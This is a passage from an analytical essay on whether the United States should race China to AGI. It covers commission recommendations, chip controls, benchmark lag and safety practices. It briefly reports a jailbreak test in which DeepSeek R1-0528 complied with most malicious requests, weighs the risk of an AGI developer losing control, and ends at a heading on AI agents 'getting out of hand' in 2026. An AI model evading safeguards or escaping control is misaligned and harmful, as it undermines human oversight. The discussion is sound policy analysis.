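*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to the essay, questions the history behind the forecast, since most military technologies did not follow the pattern of the atomic bomb. A secret project makes sense if the state can stop a rival from reproducing some hard step, but it is unclear what that step would be for AGI. The software that turns a model into a useful agent is a poor candidate, since a few engineers at the author's start-up built theirs in a few months. Chips and giant data centres are better candidates, but a government can restrict a rival's access to them without running a laboratory.

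### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* makes 32 recommendations and lists an AGI programme first among the ten that the commission considered most important. All 12 members, from both parties, voted to approve the report. It asks Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and names two specific steps.

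One was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, which is a weak basis for building a data centre that takes several years to pay for itself. The other was to have the secretary of defense give a "DX Rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. DX is the highest rating in the government's system for prioritising defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any lower-rated or commercial ones, so makers of chips or electrical transformers would have to serve the project before their other customers.

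Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. The recommendation also doesn't specify who would own the resulting system or how anyone would keep it under control. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

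When Axios asked him about loss of control, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". His answer supports the premise that a Chinese win would be worse, but it doesn't address whether speeding up is worth the added danger.

According to Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, the commission is well respected in Washington, and AI policy researchers immediately began talking about its proposal. The commission defined its goal, AGI, as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so it is unclear whether the programme was supposed to stop at AGI or go on to superintelligence.

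### Did the commission show that China was racing?

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission gives its evidence about Chinese AI in its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter describes China's shock in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo beat the country's best player of the board game Go. Two months later, the Chinese government published a plan to become a leader in AI by 2030. In 2024, Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to spread the technology through the economy. The commission cites an estimate that the state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, and says a new $47.5 billion fund might bring the total to $197.5 billion.

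All this shows a determined effort to catch up in AI, but none of it is about AGI. The commission itself found that China was having "mixed success" and that the United States led in most components of AI. It cited one estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and research showing that most of China's public-private investment funds fall short of their goals.

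The journalist Garrison Lovely made this criticism on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its almost 800 pages, all in the recommendation to race for it. He also pointed out that the 2017 plan set a 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for the Chinese AI industry. By his reckoning, that is about $190 billion in today's money, less than a quarter of one forecast for the world market that year. A government that expected AGI would presumably aim higher. Lovely compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

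Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These are embarrassing but matter less, since the commission could get a chatbot's name wrong and still be right about Chinese policy. His main point is much stronger, but it shows only that the commission published no evidence. He was careful not to claim that China wasn't racing. The commissioners had classified briefings and could put what they learned into a classified annex, so they may have known more than they published.

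Kuiken's own account makes that less likely. He told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence services to warn them. He was therefore arguing for the programme as a precaution, which did not require showing what Beijing was doing. A precaution is reasonable when it carries little risk, but a crash programme may cause the race it is supposed to win. Someone who assumes the worst about a rival, whatever the intelligence services report, also cannot learn that the rival has stopped, as Germany had by 1942.

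### What Congress did

Congress has not created the programme. The closest it has come is Section 1535 of the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The section required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI by 1 April 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

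The committee's job is to plan. Under the bill text quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), it must develop a policy on evaluating, adopting and managing the risks of systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study the technologies that might lead to AGI and what adversaries are doing, which gives the Pentagon a reason to look for the evidence that the commission didn't publish. But the act does not define AGI, as Lawfare noted.

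Section 6601 of the same act deals with Aschenbrenner's worry about theft. It requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Aschenbrenner had much stricter measures in mind, including sealed rooms and prison sentences.

### Would being first bring lasting dominance?

The case for a crash programme depends heavily on the first premise of the outrace argument, that being first brings a lasting advantage. The main reason to believe this is that AI progress may compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's first doubling of AI capability takes six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before because better AI does the research. After eleven and a quarter months, the developer will have completed four doublings (6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75), while a rival that started six months later won't have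 finished its first. If every doubling took six months, the rival would always be one doubling behind.

So the same lead in months can be trivial or enormous, depending on how progress accelerates. But the accelerating series can't go on forever, because it would reach infinite capability after 12 months. Something has to slow it down, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take. If this happens early, the rival ends up only modestly behind, but if it happens late, the leader may already have systems that the rival can't understand or match.

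An advantage could also build more gradually through the economy. The research institute RAND has modelled when this would make a temporary lead last. Its model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it, their hardware and, in some versions, their capital. For example, a leader that earns more money from its better AI can buy more chips and use them to improve its AI further. A country that reached AGI first but was slow to use it might never start this cycle.

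#### Theft and copying

The easiest way for a follower to catch up is to copy the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A large model's weights may fill terabytes, but according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. In the example above, a rival that stole the leader's model after four doublings would gain all four at once.

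A thief would still need enough chips and electricity to run the model on a large scale. Aschenbrenner expected China to have both, because he thought its older chip-making methods were good enough and it could build power stations faster than the United States. If he is right about China's capacity and about weak security, an American lead cannot last unless security improves dramatically. That supports his case for secure laboratories, but it also means that a sprint without them would give China much of the technology it needs.

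#### Nuclear weapons

Dominating a nuclear power is much harder than beating Iraq. The political scientist James Fearon discusses the problem in *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution*, an essay in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers or to build a perfect missile shield, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

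The defender has an advantage because it needs only a few of its launchers to survive. Suppose a country has 50 well-hidden launchers and its enemy has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy destroys all 50 only about 8% of the time. Even at 99% per launcher, at least one survives about 40% of the time. The defender can improve its odds by adding launchers or decoys.

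But the chances may not be independent. A new sensor that made the oceans transparent would expose every submarine at once. Aschenbrenner has this kind of breakthrough in mind, and he even speculates about switching off an enemy's nuclear weapons from a distance. Nobody can rule out an invention that only a superintelligence could think of, or estimate how likely one is. Countermeasures also work only if the defender knows what threat it faces, so the most dangerous breakthrough would be a secret one that the leader could use quickly.

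The leading country could not test its whole plan without starting a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that current assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A president would have to risk losing several American cities by relying on a system that had never faced a real enemy. Even an advantage that looked decisive in simulations might therefore be of little use for coercion unless the rival also believed in it.

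Fear of a disarming strike could still cause a war. Rendall and colleagues note that even if Fearon is right, states that worry about losing their deterrent may be quick to attack in a crisis.

Cyber offence is probably the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into military power, because it needs no new factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be able to shut down an older military by hacking alone. The same systems could also find and repair weaknesses, but the country in the lead would have them first. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems. The advantage is serious but may not last, since a state that survives the first attack can disconnect and rebuild.

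#### From the laboratory to the factory

Most other military uses require physical production. New weapons have to be procured and manufactured, and soldiers have to learn to use them. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) lists physical limits on the race itself, including advanced chip factories and the lithography machines inside them, electricity, and skilled labour. It puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. It also raises the question of whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years.

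Some of these limits favour the United States and others favour China. The United States and its partners have better chips, but by Aschenbrenner's own account China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. He expects robots to overcome such bottlenecks by building more factories and more robots. They might, but the first robots would have to be made in factories that need building, and the rival would use that time.

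China may also benefit from AI without reaching AGI first. In March 2026, staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that Chinese manufacturers were using open models to generate industrial data, and that doing so depended less and less on access to the best chips. American controls on the computing power used in training might therefore not stop China from building advantages in its physical economy. This is a problem for the commission's earlier proposal, which focused on reaching AGI first.

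Jacob Stokes examines the step from technology to power more directly in *Superpowers and AGI*, the August 2026 report from CNAS. He offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops, and argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would have to apply it cost-effectively. An AI-designed drone is not cost-effective, for instance, if the enemy can shoot it down with something far cheaper.

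Talk of a race makes it easy to overlook that a country could lose power while trying to win. It could spend so much on being first that it neglected its factories, or alarm its allies so badly that they turned elsewhere. Its rival might meanwhile win customers around the world with models that were cheaper and good enough. CNAS (2026) featured the report in September and connected it to Washington's decisions about how far to restrict China's access to advanced chips and how to regulate capable Chinese open models, neither of which a race to build the first AGI would settle.

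Stokes's argument is about AGI, which he defines loosely, while Aschenbrenner's is about superintelligence, so both could be right. Armies and companies would have to adopt human-level AI much as they adopted earlier technologies, so the first country to have it would probably gain a large but temporary advantage. For lasting dominance over a nuclear power, AI research would also have to accelerate for a long time before hitting a limit, and the leader would have to keep its models secret and find a way around the rival's deterrent before the rival reacted. This is possible, but the evidence for it is mostly analogy and conjecture.

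Doubts about dominance also reduce the risk worth running. If the United States would be weaker but still independent after China reached AGI first, a Chinese win is less bad than the outrace argument assumes, and *C* in the formula moves closer to *U*.

Officials may act on the premise whether or not it is true. RAND ran exercises in which participants had to advise the American government on the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes.

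## China's AI programme

The outrace argument assumes that China is racing to AGI and could get there first. Whether it is racing depends on the aims of its government, companies and armed forces, which may differ. Its chance of getting there first depends mainly on how far its developers trail American ones and how many advanced chips they can use.

### What the government wants

The AI+ Initiative is the fullest statement of China's national AI strategy. Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in it, according to the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The initiative resembles the 2015 Internet+ policy and aims to spread AI through Chinese industry. Its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems.

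The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI, but only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people.

China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country benefits much more from using electricity widely than from being the first to generate it. Officials who think of AI this way have less reason to rush than officials who compare it to the atomic bomb.

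The government's actions have mostly matched its words. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and co-wrote the April 2026 paper *When the Chips Are Down*, examined those actions with the researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China in 2025. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the state was helping companies of all sizes get computing power and data. When Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government promoted adoption harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led project would need to do.

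The state's heavy spending on chip factories doesn't show whether it is pursuing AGI, since China would also want its own chips for ordinary industry or to escape American sanctions. Its response to Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell them to China, the Chinese government was reluctant to let them in because it wanted to protect domestic chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within a few years would probably have accepted every chip on offer.

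None of this rules out a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. But an AGI project would need an enormous number of chips, and Chinese companies are already short of them, so they would probably notice if the state started taking more.

### What companies and the military want

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (a Beijing start-up now also called Z.AI) have all said they want to build AGI. Moonshot's Kimi models compete directly with the best American systems, and the company usually releases a major new model every six months.

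Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American rivals. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that training ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think AGI would need a body and experience of the physical world. If they are right, China's strength in manufacturing robots may matter more, and a lead in chatbots less, than Washington assumes.

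The evidence on the military is much thinner. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the companies behind China's most advanced models are all civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. The essay is a polemic against American chip restrictions, which Washington partly justifies by pointing to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the army. Even if the essay is right about the companies, it does not show what the military buys or uses, since an army can download an open-weight model free and without a contract. But military demand for drones, targeting software or hacking tools would not show that China was racing to AGI, since all of these are useful without it.

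### How far behind is China?

The newest estimate of the lead is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He counts back from the day a company published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as well on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

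Kimi's lag grew over those 29 days because its score stayed the same. A finished model falls one day further behind every day until the company releases a better one. The lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counted from that date, the model was only 52 days behind.

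Raschka compares open-weight models with proprietary ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States because China makes the best open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. But the comparison leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba claimed Qwen4-Max rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in performance. If so, China may be closer to the United States than Kimi's performance suggests.

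The research group Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models using an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the lag on hacking tasks and reports its latest results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

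| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
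| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Most of these estimates put the lag between two and seven months, and it seems to have shrunk since 2025. It also varies widely between capabilities. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 the third most capable model in the world, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). That month, the British and American governments published a joint test of its hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark in the test gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

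Its successor has largely caught up with where the Americans were in June. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from that month, at breaking into three new simulated networks, though neither could get through the hardest one. The two tests were only a few months apart, but a planner worried about cyberattacks would have drawn very different conclusions from them.

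### Why the estimates disagree

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. Business Today (2026) quotes the Stanford index's statement that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

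These percentages are hard to convert into months because the indices use different scales. On the index Raschka chose, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, a gap of 8%, or about three months. On Epoch's index, the average gap was longer, at four months, but it was only 8 points, or about 5% of a leading model's score.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Stanford found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch found no Chinese model at the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it much more capable.

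Even with perfect tests, the measured gap between Chinese and American models would depend on the method, because the models come out months apart. The blogger scaling01 describes three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose that American models scored 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. Counting from the first American model to beat it gives a lag of three months. Counting from the last American model that it beats gives nine months. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores puts the frontier at 105 in April, which gives six months. Raschka uses the first method, so his figures are at the low end of what the same data could support.

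New releases also change the rankings abruptly. On the broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at release, three points behind the leader and ahead of three top American models. By 4 December, after new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. Some of that change may be due to differences in the tests between versions of the index. Kimi K3 fell similarly, from third in July to ninth in September.

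Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models, which matter most in a race to AGI. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. If an American company releases a model four months after building it and a Chinese company releases one after a month, the real American lead is three months longer than the public one.

#### Training on rivals' answers

The most consequential dispute is over distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train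 an Alibaba model, and could reuse the answers as often as they liked without paying for them again.

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The dispute matters a great deal for the outrace argument, because distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. A developer that relied on it entirely would also find it very hard to get in front, since it would need a better model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers warned that depending on it too much could stifle original work. Even if China is only three months behind, its chance of winning may therefore be smaller than that lag suggests.

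### Chips, power and people

China's biggest disadvantage is compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released by the American company xAI in early 2025, took 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, took 4.2 × 10²⁴, about 1/83 as many, but scored higher on Epoch's index (145 against 139). Kimi K2 Thinking used a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The largest estimate for a Chinese model from 2025 is 1.5 × 10²⁵, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though Epoch calls that figure speculative.

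Chinese developers have become very good at getting more out of fewer chips. But a follower can save a lot of computing power because others have already found out what works. A developer at the frontier has to spend computing power on experiments that fail, and if AI begins to do most AI research, the developer will also need chips to run every automated researcher. So the chip shortage may hurt China more when it is close to AGI than it has so far.

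China cannot quickly make up for its chip shortage with domestic production, since its chipmakers were years behind when the U.S.-China commission reported in 2024. Many Chinese developers have instead rented American chips in data centres outside China.

Electricity and talent are less of a problem for China. It has built new generating capacity much faster than the United States. Its researchers wrote 41% of the most-cited papers in the Stanford index, though the index counted 30 leading models from China and 50 from the United States. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that China's advantages are a strong industrial base, plenty of sector-specific data and mid-level talent, which suit a strategy of spreading AI through the economy.

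### DeepSeek R1 and export controls

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, which was cheaper than similar American models and upset stock markets around the world. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind American models, a longer lag than the best Chinese models had in 2026. It was a shock because a Chinese company had come so close despite two years of American restrictions on chips, and with a training run that Epoch estimates was a fifth the size of GPT-4's.

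The US restrictions on chip sales to China began in October 2022, when the Biden administration stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market, and in April 2025 the US government banned its sale to China as well.

Opponents of the controls thought R1 proved them right. The Cairo Review argues that DeepSeek's success and Huawei's effort to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China show how hard it is to slow Chinese companies down. It adds that the policy has cost American and allied chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars. Supporters drew the opposite conclusion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that people had overhyped DeepSeek, and that with unlimited compute it "might become a closer competitor". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump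 had been right to scrap Biden's executive order on AI.

R1 alone could not settle the argument, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted. The events of November 2026 are better evidence. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced "super intelligence" chips, the administration's term for AI chips. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import. American companies have meanwhile become better at blocking distillation.

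The chip rule and the new safeguards against distillation both seem to be working. People familiar with the companies' plans told Reuters that Z.AI had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because of the safeguards (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

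A company's average lag grows with the time between its releases. Suppose a company is always two months behind on the day it releases a model. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows to eight months just before the next release and averages five. With a release every twelve months, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. The lag for China as a whole would be shorter, since other Chinese companies release models in between. Ahmed (2026) estimates in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as long as nine months.

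These reports rely on anonymous sources, and companies that want Washington to ease the controls have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties. Chinese developers may also adapt again. Z.AI has just released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times as large. Still, if the controls can add several months to the American lead without American laboratories speeding up, they are a much safer way to stay ahead than a sprint. But they may also push Beijing to regard AI as a contest it has to win.

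### How the race story spread in Washington

Many people in Washington believe that the Chinese state is sprinting to AGI, though it may not be. Transformer traces the idea to Beijing's 2017 AI plan. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

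Other companies found the idea useful too. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending. Under Biden, people who thought AGI was near gained influence. They feared that whoever built it first would have a decisive strategic advantage, and they favoured export controls to keep China from being first. Some had worked at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes.

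Under Trump, the same race became an argument for different policies. Several of his advisers did not believe AGI was near. David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", so he wanted to sell American chips widely, including to China. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, had already warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that people in Washington could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

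The story has therefore supported both restricting chip sales and expanding them, which suggests that many people chose their policy first. It remains powerful. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI. Two days later, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*).

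But a claim can be true even if people profit from it, as warnings about Hitler were when arms makers profited from them. Many people who believe in the race have nothing to sell, and its critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the think tanks Transformer criticises. The lobbying explains why the premise of a race spread with so little scrutiny, but testing that premise requires evidence from China. The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "dangerous fiction" for a state-run race to decisive advantage, but gives much less support for applying it to what Chinese companies are doing.

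### Intentions and capabilities

Defence planners can reasonably reply that intentions can change within weeks while capabilities take years to build, so a prudent government prepares for what a rival could do. Washington's intentions changed abruptly over the atomic bomb, and China's 2017 AI plan came only two months after AlphaGo's victory. If Xi Jinping became convinced that AGI was near and decisive, he could order the leading companies to pool their chips and researchers, and officials could start from the line about AGI in the Five-Year Plan.

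The reply is right that Beijing's present aims are a poor guarantee of its future ones. But planners should also watch China's chip supply, which Xi cannot expand simply by ordering it. A Chinese sprint that began in 2027 would start with the chips China had then, fewer than its companies already want. Pooling them might allow one very large training run, but would leave fewer chips for everyone else's. Stolen model weights or a breakthrough in efficiency could change this quickly, which is a reason to improve security in American laboratories and follow Chinese research closely.

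Intelligence services could also look for signs of a state-run project. The state might take chips from companies, gather prominent researchers in one place, or tell developers to stop publishing their weights, much as American physicists stopped publishing fission research during the Second World War. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. Alibaba, for example, kept Qwen4-Max's weights private, perhaps because it wants customers to pay for the model. Several signs together would be much stronger evidence than anything in the commission's 2024 report.

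Planners also tend to assume that a rival's intentions change independently of what their own country does. The first line of Trump's 2025 AI plan declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This gives Americans who want Beijing to stay uninterested in a race to AGI a reason to be careful about declaring one.

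## Chinese-led and American-led AGI compared

A Chinese company could reach AGI first even if China isn't racing to build it. In the formula, the gap between *U* and *C* is how much worse that would be than an American win, and it determines how much extra danger a race is worth. The size of the gap depends on whether anyone controls the AGI, how the winner governs at home and treats other countries, and whether people can undo the winner's mistakes.

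### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that democracies must lead in AI. It describes two possible worlds in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to resemble a "country of geniuses in a data center".

In the first scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, curbed distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match a big American advance in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to fix weaknesses in their software and set international norms, and their lead gives them leverage over Beijing. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

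In the second scenario, Washington has done none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres, running cheaper models that are good enough, give Beijing influence over many poorer markets.

America leads in both of Anthropic's scenarios, by a lot in one and a little in the other, so comparing them doesn't show whether American AGI would be better than Chinese AGI. Anthropic also leaves out two ways an American win could turn out badly: a loss of control, and an American government that abuses the technology. It sells the models that its proposals would protect from Chinese competition, although that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

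Some people in the AI safety community have questioned this way of thinking for years. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?*, Sourbut (2023) complained to the Center for AI Safety about its newsletter's coverage and warned that some oversimplified ways of discussing the competition were dangerous. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked on LessWrong whether anyone had justified the assumption that Chinese government AGI would be worse. He is neither American nor Chinese, and it wasn't obvious to him which side to cheer for.

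Erich Grunewald, replying to Tomás B., preferred American AGI to Chinese AGI but thought that people rarely get to choose between the two. More often, they can affect whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or only 3 to 6 months after. In his view, even someone who finds Chinese AGI frightening should ask how much the extra months of American lead would change.

### Control

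If the winner loses control of its AGI, the developers' nationality hardly matters. The more likely this is, the less there is to gain from an American win over a Chinese one. With *U* at 1 and *C* at 0.5, the gain is 0.45 if either winner would have a 10% chance of losing control, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.05 at 90%. The gain is larger if Chinese developers are more likely to lose control than American ones. For example, it is 0.5 if the risk is 10% for the Americans and 20% for the Chinese.

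American companies publish much more about safety. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

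The leading American companies also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will then add. Jackson Wagner, who also replied to Tomás B., asked whether any Chinese laboratory had published anything as detailed, and whether anyone had resigned from one in protest at its safety policies. But a company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped a pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate.

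Independent grades show large differences among American companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, but xAI and Meta got a D. The Chinese companies Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or D−. On this evidence, a win by xAI or Meta would be little safer than a win by a Chinese company.

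China's law is stricter in that, since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under official guidance, companies should test for 31 risks, and a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Much of this is censorship, and a model that avoids discussing Tiananmen Square may still be dangerous when it runs as an agent. But the system gives officials experience inspecting models and the power to block a model's release.

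The Communist Party tolerates no rival to its power, so it has reason to fear a machine it cannot command and might shut one down sooner than Washington would. But officials in authoritarian systems often have good reason to hide the problems they find, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. A worried engineer in China would have to warn the party privately and hope it listened, whereas an American engineer could also go to the press.

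Chinese companies sometimes give up capability for safety. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which weakened the model's hacking skills. But the company then published the weights, so anyone with enough chips can try to train the missing skills back in.

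#### The American break-ins of 2026

The best-documented cases of AI agents getting out of hand in 2026 come from American companies.

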